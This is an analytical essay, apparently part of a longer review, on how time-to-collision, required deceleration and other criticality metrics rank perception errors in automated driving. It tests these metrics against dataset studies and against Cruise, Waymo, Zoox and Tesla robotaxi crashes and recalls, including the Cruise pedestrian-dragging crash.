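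For 19 s of one nuScenes recording, AB3DMOT tracked a nonexistent car-sized object about 25 m ahead of a vehicle driving at roughly 8 m/s. TTC stayed between 3 and 7 s and the required braking between 0.2 and 1.6 m/s², so no single moment looked alarming. But over the whole period, the false speed reduction totaled 7.2 m/s, almost the vehicle's entire speed.

In the object list, the object's reported speed can't have matched its reported positions. At a distance of 25 m, a TTC of at most 7 s means a closing speed of at least 3.6 m/s. At that speed, the vehicle would have gained 68 m on the object over 19 s and driven through it, yet the object was still about 25 m ahead. A program could have detected this mismatch without any labels.

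The measure that gives 7.2 m/s is better read as a ranking that gives weight to persistent errors than as a prediction of how much the vehicle would have slowed down. Each frame uses the recorded speed and ignores any braking that earlier frames would have caused, so the worst false car on nuScenes scores 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, which is more speed than any car could lose.

The study's main example of a missed object is more worrying. For about 16 s of an Argoverse 2 recording, BEVFusion failed to detect a real car in the vehicle's own lane. The braking demand peaked at 2.4 m/s², which the study classes as moderate, because both vehicles in the recording slowed down and stopped normally. A car that depended on BEVFusion's output might not have braked at all, but a filter with a threshold of 3.5 m/s² would drop the clip even with perfect labels.

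The table shows the results for cars in nuScenes. A track is one object followed over time, and a missed track counts as critical if the braking demand reaches 4 m/s².

| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tracks | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Total false speed reduction | 60,242 m/s | 39,955 m/s | 4,723 m/s |
| Missed tracks | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| Critical missed tracks | 696 | 764 | 919 |

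BEVFusion reported about a tenth as many false cars as the other two systems but missed more real cars than either of them. This may be partly because the study used the same confidence threshold of 0.1 for all three systems, although their confidence values aren't comparable.

The study also reports that 42 per cent of the 3,237 missed tracks with a braking demand above 3 m/s² never had a TTC below 2 s. Most of these objects were probably not dangerous, so the figure does not show that TTC overlooks many dangerous misses. The collision check ignores lanes, and roughly 90 per cent of the critical missed cars in nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, with median sideways distances of more than 20 m.

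With a stricter check, which predicts one path for each vehicle, the number of missed tracks that received a score fell from 12,446 to 303, and the number rated critical or worse fell from 2,946 to 47. The rank correlation between the new measure and required deceleration rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Much of the apparent difference between the two measures therefore came from objects far off to the side.

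The paper recommends its measures for finding errors to examine, not for certifying a system as safe. Its results cover only cars and trucks, so they don't include missed poles, gates or chains.

### Which missed objects count

Ordinary detection benchmarks penalise a missed car on the far side of a motorway barrier as much as one straight ahead. Safety evaluations therefore use criticality metrics as relevance filters, so that an error counts only if it concerns an object the vehicle needed to detect. *EPSM*, for example, weights each missed object by its criticality times the likely severity of a collision. However, an object that the filter wrongly rates as irrelevant can go undetected without lowering the score.

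Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, tested such filters on DeepAccident, a collection of simulated crashes. They selected 159 scenarios (4,995 frames) in which the test car collides with another vehicle. They gave each metric the true positions and recorded how often it rated that vehicle as critical before the crash.

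| Metric | Scenarios with at least one alarm | Share of frames with an alarm | Average time from first alarm to crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, 1 s threshold | 97.7% | 17.1% | 1.1 s |
| TTC, 4 s threshold | 97.7% | 34.6% | 2.6 s |
| RSS safe distances, 1 m lateral margin | 89.5% | 18.8% | 1.7 s |
| Time-to-brake, 1 s threshold | 100% | 74.9% | 5.7 s |
| Time-to-accident, 1.5 s threshold | 100% | 97.6% | 5.7 s |
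| SACRED distances | 100% | 97.9% | 5.7 s |

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for safe distances, and SACRED is a similar set based on German motorway rules. Time-to-accident is meant to measure the time left before a collision when a road user starts to evade.

With a TTC threshold of 4 s, the vehicle that the test car was about to hit counted as irrelevant in about two-thirds of the frames. A detector could have missed it in all of those frames without penalty. Some of the early frames may well have been harmless, but the dataset doesn't mark when the danger began.

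Gamerdinger and colleagues tried two improvements. Rating each pair of vehicles from both points of view raised the share of frames flagged by RSS from 18.8 to 37.5 per cent. They also combined metrics in pairs, flagging a frame if either metric did. TTC with a braking-distance rule flagged 63.7 per cent of frames, and time-to-accident with SACRED flagged all of them.

That perfect result means little because every vehicle in the test was heading for a crash, so a rule that labelled everything critical would also have scored 100 per cent. The sample size is also uncertain. The reported scenario shares, such as 97.7 and 89.5 per cent, are possible with 86 scenarios but not with 159, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

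A later paper from the same group, *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, also includes harmless objects. It uses 480 DeepAccident scenarios, each seen from four vehicles, totalling 161,744 frames and about 5.5 million labelled objects. Time-to-accident and SACRED had near-perfect results on the crashes because they flagged almost every object, and only about 8 per cent of the objects flagged by either metric were critical.

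Almost all the pedestrians that time-to-collision (TTC) flagged were critical, but it found only 3 per cent of the critical ones. A pedestrian on the kerb usually isn't on a collision course until they step out, so a constant-speed model gives no warning before then.

The paper proposes a measure that checks whether the vehicle could reach the same area as a pedestrian walking at 2.8 m/s. It also treats any pedestrian on the road ahead within twice the braking distance as critical. The measure found 45 per cent of the critical pedestrians, and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. This is a large improvement on TTC, but a safety evaluation that used the measure would still leave out more than half of the critical pedestrians.

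The group also trained statistical models to predict criticality from an object's type, position, size, relative speed and visibility to the sensors. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It found 94 per cent of critical objects across all road users, and 93 per cent of its alarms were correct.

These figures measure agreement with the paper's own labels, because there is no accepted definition of a critical object. One labelling method combines TTC, RSS and an index based on speed and TTC. The other checks whether an object could reach the vehicle's path, which is close to how the new pedestrian measure works, so some agreement between the two is expected. The group also chose the alarm thresholds of its trained models on the test data, which makes their results look better than they would on new data. All the data came from a simulator with exact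 positions, whereas a car using the random forest on the road would have to produce its own object list, which could contain errors.

### When the predicted path is wrong

Misclassifying an object can also distort a metric that uses predicted paths. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, cite a fatal crash in which a self-driving system classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. The path it predicted for the pedestrian varied with the label. Any collision time based on those paths would have varied too, even if the pedestrian kept moving the same way.

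Predictors can also be wrong about which vehicle will go first. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros et al., 2025) tested four prediction models on nuScenes scenes in which two vehicles' paths cross or merge. Such models predict several possible futures, but sometimes all of them have the same outcome, such as the other car yielding. In some cases the models still predicted the wrong order just before the actual order became physically inevitable. Standard accuracy scores can hide this error because they measure the average distance between predicted and actual positions, which may be similar whether or not the order is right.

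*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) shows how a prediction error can reach the planner. One predictor gave too low a probability to a nearby car turning right, so the planner did not account for the risk of hitting it. With a better-calibrated predictor, whose probabilities more closely match how often events happen, the same planner adjusted its path. The example is a single scene, so it does not show how common this problem is.

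### The articulated bus and the towed pickup

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a prediction error much like the one in the invented bus example. On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus in San Francisco pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car's software detected both sections of the bus, but then the rear section blocked the car's view of the front one. When the bus slowed, the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that it would pull the rear section along. The car braked too late and ran into the back of the bus. The faulty code had been in use since January, and Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles.

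Once the bus was slowing in front of the car, the situation was ordinary car-following, where TTC works best. A constant-speed formula applied to the rear section alone would have shown the gap closing. Cruise's more elaborate prediction was worse because it also included the rest of the bus. Simple measures can therefore check a predictor, provided they use measured speeds rather than the predicted path.

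The December 2023 collisions of two Waymo cars with the same towed pickup are less clear, because Waymo didn't state in its report to NHTSA what path its software predicted. Waymo attributed the problem to an unusual combination in which the pickup's rearmost axle was steered sharply to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle and didn't follow in the tow truck's track. If the software predicted, for instance, that the pickup would swing back into line behind the tow truck, a score based on that path would have shown no collision.

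With correct positions, TTC would have triggered an alarm, but required deceleration might not have. At an assumed closing speed of 2 m/s, TTC falls below 1.5 s when the gap is 3 m, whereas required deceleration doesn't pass 3.5 m/s² until the gap is about 0.6 m. The second collision suggests a repeatable error, since a random lapse would be unlikely to affect two cars approaching the same pickup. Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare and updated the software on all 444 vehicles.

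Even a metric with perfect input may handle articulated vehicles badly. In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) note that existing versions of TTC treat each vehicle as one rigid body, although a tractor and its trailer can point in different directions. They developed a version with a separate footprint for each section and tested it on 30 simulated encounters in which a lorry cut in front of a car. It correctly identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, compared with 7 for the existing two-dimensional formula. It offered little advantage for rear-end collisions, the kind that Cruise's car had with the bus.

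### Unexpected braking with a vehicle behind

False objects and wrong predictions can make a car brake when it shouldn't. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles that could brake unexpectedly when a car or cyclist suddenly came up close behind. Cruise gave three possible reasons: a wrong prediction of the path of the car or cyclist behind, less precise sensing at very short range, or a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead. Only the third reason resembles the false car in the steam.

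A metric that covers only the road ahead gives no warning here, because that road may be empty. Suppose the robotaxi is driving at 15 m/s and another car is 10 m behind it at 17 m/s. The following car's TTC is 5 s, and it can avoid a collision by braking at only 0.2 m/s². If the robotaxi then brakes at 6 m/s² for no reason and the driver behind takes a second to react, that driver must brake at about 12 m/s², which is more than a car can manage on a dry road.

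Rating the encounter from both vehicles' points of view, as Gamerdinger and colleagues suggest, would catch a follower who was closing fast, but it would still score the example above as harmless until the robotaxi braked. Filtering by headway would work better there, since the follower is only 0.6 s behind, but it would also keep a lot of ordinary tailgating.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions, all with a safety driver on board. Cruise presented data that it said showed its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. In July 2024, NHTSA asked for a recall based on software updates that Cruise had already made. The updates improved perception, prediction and planning, so the filing doesn't show which component was most at fault.

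### Zoox in Las Vegas

Prediction errors can also matter in traffic that does not look harmless, as when an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. According to the recall report that Zoox filed with NHTSA, the car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. The software predicted with too much confidence that the car would keep going, planned a path on that basis, and could not respond in time once the prediction proved wrong. Nobody was hurt.

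Zoox's simulations showed that this could happen only above 40 mph. The usual measures also indicate more danger at such speeds. If the other car's front is about to enter the lane 30 m ahead, a robotaxi at 40 mph has a TTC of 1.7 s and must brake at 5.3 m/s² to stop in time, compared with 2.7 s and 2.1 m/s² at 25 mph. A filter that kept only cases needing at least 3.5 m/s² of braking would therefore keep the 40 mph case and drop the other. A search that raised the robotaxi's speed and moved the other car closer would also move towards the failure.

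The alarm would partly rest on the same mistake that Zoox's software made. A constant-speed model also assumes that a creeping car will keep creeping, so it predicts that the car will enter the lane. This does no harm when choosing tests, because the scenario ends up in the catalogue either way. But if the formula were used as a check inside the automated car, it would have produced the same faulty prediction until the other car stopped.

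## Low-speed collisions with poles, gates and chains

Slow approaches to fixed objects are harder to pick out with the usual measures than the Zoox collision. The pole in the worked examples comes from a real crash. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving to a passenger through an alley lined with wooden utility poles on both sides. Wessling (2024) reports in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* that the poles stood level with the road rather than behind a kerb, and that yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. The car pulled over and hit a pole at 8 mph. It suffered some damage, and nobody was hurt.

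### The utility pole in Phoenix

In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo listed four conditions, all of which had to hold for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
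4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have steered around.

Waymo didn't define the damage score. Presumably it separates things a car can drive over, such as a plastic bag, from things it must avoid. Software can only score an object it has detected, so the perception system had probably detected the pole but gave the wrong estimate of the damage a collision would cause. This may or may not have been a learned failure, since a trained model could have produced the score, or an engineer could have set it by hand for every object of that type.

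If the pole was in the object list at roughly the right position, the vehicle's own data would have given about the same scores as independent labels: a time-to-collision (TTC) of 1.4 s and a required deceleration of 1.3 m/s² at a distance of 5 m. But a program that calculates TTC might skip objects with a low damage score, as it sensibly would with plastic bags. It would then return an infinite TTC and a required deceleration of zero for a pole that the sensors had detected correctly. A severity-weighted metric that estimated harm from the damage score would also rank the pole at the bottom.

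Those figures assume that the car was heading straight for the pole, which is true only near the end of a pullover. While the car drives parallel to a row of poles, a constant-heading model predicts no contact with any of them. If the car points at the pole for only the last 3 m, TTC drops from infinity to 0.8 s in one step, and required deceleration jumps from zero to 2.1 m/s². A filter with a TTC threshold of 1.5 s would flag this less than a second before impact. A filter with a required-deceleration threshold of 3.5 m/s² would flag it only in the last half second. A metric based on the planned path could flag it earlier if it treated every object in the list as solid.

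Neither formula takes the map as an input, so two alleys with identical poles and approaches would get identical scores, even if the car would hit the pole only in the alley without the hard road edge. The fourth condition is a bigger problem for testers, because if a car had been parked next to the pole, the software would have steered around the car and probably missed the pole too. A search program that makes scenarios harder by adding vehicles close to the test car could therefore have hidden the fault.

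Waymo began installing corrected software on 29 May, eight days after the crash, and all 672 vehicles had both the software and a new map by 6 June. The new map added hard road edges near poles, which Waymo's specifications already called for. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been there for two years.

### Gates and chains

Waymo's robotaxis had been hitting gates and chains since at least 2022. Waymo's recall report, filed with NHTSA on 12 May 2025, covers 1,212 vehicles and 16 collisions. NHTSA had asked about seven of the collisions, which happened between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024. Waymo then told the agency about nine more that happened between 28 February and 11 December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury.

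Waymo's report leaves open whether the vehicles failed to detect the obstacles or failed to respond to them, and the two failures would give different scores. The report includes no speeds, although Government Technology describes the collisions as low-speed. The table assumes a true distance of 3 m and a speed of 6 mph, the speed at which a Tesla robotaxi later hit a chain.

| What went wrong | Score from the vehicle's own object list | Score from independent labels |
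|---|---|---|
| The software missed the chain | TTC infinite, no braking needed | TTC 1.1 s, 1.2 m/s² |
| The software placed the chain 3 m too far away | TTC 2.2 s, 0.6 m/s² | TTC 1.1 s, 1.2 m/s² |
| The software detected the chain correctly but didn't respond | TTC 1.1 s, 1.2 m/s² | TTC 1.1 s, 1.2 m/s² |

Independent labels would bring TTC below 1.5 s in all three cases, but required deceleration would still be low.

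These objects are also harder to label than cars. A labeller's box around a half-open gate covers part of the gap a car can drive through, so TTC would predict a collision for a car that passes safely. If the labeller leaves the gate out because it isn't a road user, TTC is infinite for a car about to hit it.

Waymo wrote that when NHTSA's inquiry began, it had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement and was working on software updates. It began rolling out the release that completed this work on 7 November 2024, and every car had it by 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions happened during the rollout, on 11 December, so that car may have had either the old or the new version. Waymo claims that the release made such collisions significantly less likely, but its report contains no before-and-after figures.

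### How the federal inquiry ended

NHTSA opened its inquiry on 13 May 2024 with 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes and none with a reported injury. The Waymo was the only vehicle being driven in the crashes, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024). The agency understood that either the software had been in control throughout or a test driver had taken over moments before.

Ten days later, the list had grown to 31 incidents in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024). The pole crash was the last entry, with a link to a YouTube video because NHTSA didn't yet have a crash report number for it. The agency said it knew of no injuries, but complained that several cars had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

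That standard reverses the usual interpretation of a criticality score. A tester looking for hard scenarios would drop a clip with a required deceleration of 1.3 m/s², but a regulator looking at a collision would conclude from the same number that the driver had ample room to stop and no excuse for not doing so.

NHTSA also asked for the material needed to score each crash on both inputs: video of the 30 seconds before contact, the planned path, the predicted paths of other road users, and the speeds involved. In a second letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked which metrics Waymo used to assess safety and for their values. It also asked for monthly mileage and incident counts for each area, which are enough to calculate a collision rate.

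NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2025, after 14 months, without further action. *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that the agency cited the two recalls and its analysis of the available data. By then NHTSA had 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one involved an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The rise from 17 crashes probably comes partly from a wider definition, because the second letter extended the inquiry to any contact with a stationary object or vehicle that could reasonably cause damage.

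The 109 crashes included one injury, a share of about 1 per cent, but with so few injuries the true share could be as high as about 5 per cent. Without mileage data, the count also can't show how often a Waymo hits something.

### Tesla's robotaxis under software and remote control

Crash reports to NHTSA include a short narrative, which Tesla used to withhold as confidential business information. In May 2026 it released the narratives of 17 crashes that happened in Austin, Texas, between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* and Alvarez's (2026) *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* both list them in full. Alvarez attributes eight to third parties, such as drivers who ran into the back of a stopped Tesla. Software was driving in seven others, and a remote operator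 was driving in the remaining two.

In the software group, one car turned left into a car park and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Another touched a wooden electrical pole at 1 mph while backing out of a blocked alley. Two cars clipped something with a side mirror, one hit a kerb while reversing, and another hit a kerb at 17 mph as it pulled over with a punctured tyre. The seventh struck a dog at 27 mph after slowing and steering away.

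The safety monitor asked for help before both remote-control crashes. In July 2025 the software did not move the car forward, so a remote operator took over, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 a remote operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also attributes both crashes to remote operators. They are therefore not learned failures, although the software had needed help before each one.

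In a third crash, in May 2026, a remote operator was guiding a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), this was the first report in which Tesla entered "remote" as the type of driver. In the reports on the fence and barricade crashes, that field was blank or listed somebody in the car. Anyone who sorted the crashes by that field alone would have blamed the software for two human errors. This confusion is less likely at Waymo, since the company told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the software and do not drive.

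Also in May 2026, a Tesla under software control turned right into a car park in Dallas and hit a thin metal chain at 5 mph, eight months after the collision with the chain in Austin. Two cases aren't enough to show that the same error caused both, but they suggest that Tesla still had a problem with chains.

The table shows when two common thresholds would have raised an alarm in these cases, given accurate positions and a straight approach at the reported speed.

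| Collision | Who was driving | Speed | Distance at which TTC falls below 1.5 s | Distance at which required deceleration passes 3.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, utility pole | Software | 8 mph | 5.4 m | 1.8 m |
| Tesla, chain in Austin | Software | 6 mph | 4.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Tesla, chain in Dallas | Software | 5 mph | 3.4 m | 0.7 m |
| Tesla, electrical pole | Software | 1 mph | 0.7 m | 0.03 m |
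| Tesla, fence | Remote operator | 8 mph | 5.4 m | 1.8 m |
| Tesla, barricade | Remote operator | 9 mph | 6.0 m | 2.3 m |
| Tesla, tree stump | Remote operator | 2 mph | 1.3 m | 0.1 m |

For the electrical pole, the deceleration alarm goes off only 3 cm before contact. The TTC alarm goes off earlier, but it also goes off whenever a car parks close to a wall, so a reviewer using it to find the chains would also have to look through much of the fleet's parking.

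TTC and required deceleration might have given no sign of the two mirror collisions. At 4 mph, one mirror touched the bed of a parked tow truck, and at 18 mph, the other touched a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street. Software often represents a car as a rectangle. If the rectangle leaves out the mirrors, or the trailer's box leaves out the hitch, the two shapes never overlap, so TTC stays infinite and required deceleration stays at zero through the contact.

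Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) and TechRadar's *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* describe a low-speed collision with bollards in August 2026 that may be another example. It belongs with the chain collisions only if the software was driving rather than a remote operator.

By autumn 2026, NHTSA's data on automated driving systems contained 43 reports on Tesla's robotaxis, up from 22 in July. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph, and UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* gives a maximum of 29 mph. In one of the newer cases, a Cybercab (Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi) carrying a passenger drove over the raised concrete edge of a car park, crossed the pavement and dropped off the kerb at up to 3 mph.

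### The argument for ranking these collisions low

These collisions rarely injure anyone, so a metric that ranks them near the bottom may be correct. Waymo's 16 collisions with gates and chains caused no injuries. No people were hurt in the seven Tesla crashes in which the car hit something while its software was driving, though one involved a dog whose injuries, if any, are unknown. Developers can run only so many tests, and testing for car-park chains leaves less time to test for children running into the road.

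NHTSA has cited low severity as a reason to close an investigation. In April 2026 it ended an inquiry into a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, covering about 2.59 million vehicles. The cars had mostly hit parked vehicles, garage doors and gates, with no reported injuries. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, NHTSA closed the case because of the incidents' low frequency and severity and Tesla's software fixes, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed. The owner has to supervise the car throughout, so the case is only partly comparable to one involving a robotaxi.

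The figures for Waymo's whole fleet also support the objection. Across 127 million miles, the fleet had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes, according to Fortune (2026). These percentages cover all types of crash, not just those with poles and gates, but a fleet that often injured people by driving into fixed objects could hardly have achieved them. Waymo wrote in the gates-and-chains filing that it had discussed with NHTSA how to evaluate comparative risk. On a comparative basis, a few collisions that only damage chains matter little next to the injuries avoided.

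The low speeds in Tesla's reports are weaker evidence than they look. The reported speed is the robotaxi's own, so a crash in which a truck hits a stopped robotaxi from behind is recorded as 0 mph. The Tesla was stationary in six of the 17 Austin crashes. The median speed is 2 mph for all 17 and 6 mph for the seven in which the car hit something under software control. A low reported speed also doesn't guarantee a mild crash. In the only crash that Tesla coded as involving hospital treatment, an SUV rear-ended a Tesla creeping forward at 2 mph.

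The speeds also depend on where the cars are allowed to drive. AutoGuide notes that Tesla restricts its driverless service to low-speed streets and car parks. A perception error that causes a scrape there might cause a more serious crash on a faster road, but the present data cover almost no such roads.

Injury counts also need careful interpretation. Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a September case in which a car under software control drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and one of the two riders claimed to have sought medical care. The two reports are compatible if the Dallas car had a safety monitor, because Tesla's total excludes miles driven with one, or if Tesla doesn't count an injury that a customer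 merely alleges.

Crash reports also leave out every near miss, including those in which a car failed to detect a chain that happened to be unhooked. The lack of injuries in the 16 collisions would not be surprising even if each collision had a 10 per cent chance of hurting somebody, because there would still be a 19 per cent chance that none of them caused an injury.

### The same error at a higher speed or near people

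The usual reply to the objection is that the next collision may involve a person or a higher speed. Even speeds like those in the table can cause injuries. Tesla recorded a minor injury when the remote operator drove into the fence at 8 mph. The Waymo, which had nobody inside, hit the pole at the same speed.

CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that in January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, braked from about 17 mph and hit a child at under 6 mph. According to NHTSA, the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school and suffered minor injuries. The software had detected the child, so this was a different kind of failure, if it was a failure at all. But it shows that contact at the speed of the Austin chain collision can hurt a pedestrian.

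Higher speeds matter far more for the risk of death, which Joksch's formula estimates from delta-v. A pole barely moves, so the car's delta-v is about equal to its impact speed:

8 mph: (3.58 / 31.74)⁴ ≈ 0.016%

30 mph: (13.4 / 31.74)⁴ ≈ 3.2%

The risk of death is about 200 times as high at 30 mph as at 8 mph. If one in 200 such collisions happened at 30 mph and the rest at 8 mph, the fast ones would account for about half of the expected deaths. The formula is rough, especially at low speeds, but the risk rises so steeply with speed that a tester can't judge an error by its typical collision speed alone.

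For the Phoenix pole, one in 200 may be too many. The pole had to be inside the road's boundaries and in the car's intended path. This mostly happens in alleys and during pullovers, where cars drive slowly. Chains and gates tend to be across entrances, where cars are also slow. The reply is stronger if the cause was general, such as a low damage score for every wooden pole, and weaker if it was specific to pullovers. Waymo left the cause blank in both recall reports.

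Failing to detect a chain doesn't show that a system will fail to detect a person, because people are larger than chains and much more common in training data. NHTSA noted that a number of the Waymo incidents happened near other road users, including pedestrians. But its list of incidents also included cars driving on the wrong side of the road, so the remark doesn't establish that anyone was standing near a gate when a Waymo hit it.

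A better reason for concern is what may be behind the chain. People put up chains and gates to keep vehicles out, often because pedestrians on the other side don't expect them. In its second letter to Waymo, NHTSA classed gates and chains that control traffic on private property as traffic control devices, along with signs and signals. On that view, driving through a chain is similar to running a red light, and damage to the car is a poor measure of the risk.

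A developer can check whether an error occurs in other conditions by simulating the original approach with a few changes. For the Phoenix pole collision, the developer could repeat the pullover at 15 and 30 mph, replace the pole with a pedestrian, and try other kinds of pole. If the old software fails only at the original pole and at low speed, the low rank is justified. If it also drives into a steel post at 30 mph, the fault is serious, even though the original collision hurt nobody.

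## The Cruise pedestrian-dragging crash and what happens after first contact

Unlike the collisions with poles and chains, the Cruise crash in San Francisco severely injured someone and would have been flagged by every usual criticality metric before contact. Those metrics miss what happened afterwards, when the robotaxi stopped and then drove on with a pedestrian underneath it. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of that analysis, along with a law firm's report on Cruise's dealings with regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two documents into one timeline and disputed several of their conclusions.

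### The crash second by second

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars drove across the intersection towards a crosswalk on the far side. A woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled.

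The table gives times relative to the robotaxi's first contact with her. The scores use her true position and treat her as stationary after she landed, since Exponent didn't know how fast she was moving.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed | TTC to the pedestrian | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph | Infinite | 0 |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph | Infinite | 0 |
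| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph | Infinite | 0 |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph | Infinite | 0 |
| −0.78 s | She lands 21.5 feet ahead of the robotaxi | 18.4 mph | 0.8 s | 5.2 m/s² |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking | 19.1 mph | 0.2 s | 17 m/s² |
| 0 s | The front bumper touches her | 18.6 mph | 0 s | No finite value |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops | 0 mph | Undefined | Undefined |
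| 1.83 to 8.8 s | The robotaxi drags her about 20 feet | Up to 7.7 mph | Undefined | Undefined |

When she landed, the robotaxi was travelling at 8.22 m/s and had 6.55 m left:

TTC = 6.55 / 8.22 = 0.8 s

a_req = 8.22² / (2 × 6.55) = 5.2 m/s²

Both values would cross the thresholds used so far, 1.5 s for TTC and 3.5 m/s² for required deceleration. If the brakes take 0.3 s to act, the required deceleration rises to 8.3 m/s², slightly more than the 8 m/s² assumed earlier for a dry road. A filter on either measure would therefore keep the recording, and a search for dangerous scenarios would count it as a success.

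The pedestrian's earlier walk across the robotaxi's lane would have scored as unremarkable. The Nissan hit her 2.4 s after she left that lane, and the robotaxi was slightly behind the Nissan, so the post-encroachment time for the crossing was more than 2.4 s.

### Danger between two other road users

For almost four seconds after the pedestrian stopped in the next lane, the robotaxi's TTC to her stayed infinite, which was correct because the robotaxi would have driven past her. The immediate danger to her was the Nissan. If it was already doing 21.7 mph one second before it hit her, its TTC was 1 s and it needed to brake at 4.9 m/s² to avoid her. An alarm at that moment would have come 3.1 s before she landed in front of the robotaxi.

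Westhofen and colleagues' definition of criticality covers the combined risk to everyone involved, so it includes this conflict. A program that scores only the test car against each other road user misses it. Scoring every pair takes more computing and raises more alarms. A scene with 20 other road users, for example, has 190 pairs among them, plus the 20 that include the test car.

The robotaxi's software was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and Exponent found that their predicted paths were consistent with a collision from 4.8 s before contact. But the software checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own. The robotaxi moved slightly to the right within its lane, perhaps to leave the pedestrian more room, and continued to accelerate.

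### Why the robotaxi drove on

The software had followed the pedestrian for 36 s, since before she reached the intersection, but lost its steady track of her about a second after the Nissan hit her. After that it recognised her only intermittently, and it braked in response to "occupied space" in front of the car rather than to a tracked person.

At first contact, a separate collision-detection system had to determine from the latest tracking data which side of the robotaxi had hit something. The lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The system wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

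The robotaxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a pedestrian. The software treated a side impact as less severe and directed the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify its position as a place to stop. The car began moving again 0.05 s after stopping.

Remote staff connected within five seconds of the first contact, too late to prevent the restart. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. Waiting would have blocked the lane a little longer, but the staff could have checked what was under the car before it moved again.

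A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. It stopped the car because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which it treated as a malfunction. Koopman notes that without that response, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The final stop was also slow. The robotaxi took three seconds to stop after the software registered the fault. It was traveling at 7.7 mph or less, so its average deceleration was under 1.2 m/s². Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that it fits Cruise's description of a less urgent mode, in which the car slows gradually.

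### Which parts were learned

The one component Exponent explicitly identifies as learned is the prediction model, which used deep learning to estimate where road users would go. The model correctly predicted that the pedestrian would clear the robotaxi's lane before the car arrived, but later failed to predict that she or the Nissan would enter that lane. This counts as a learned failure only if a predictor should be expected to foresee the result of a collision between two other road users.

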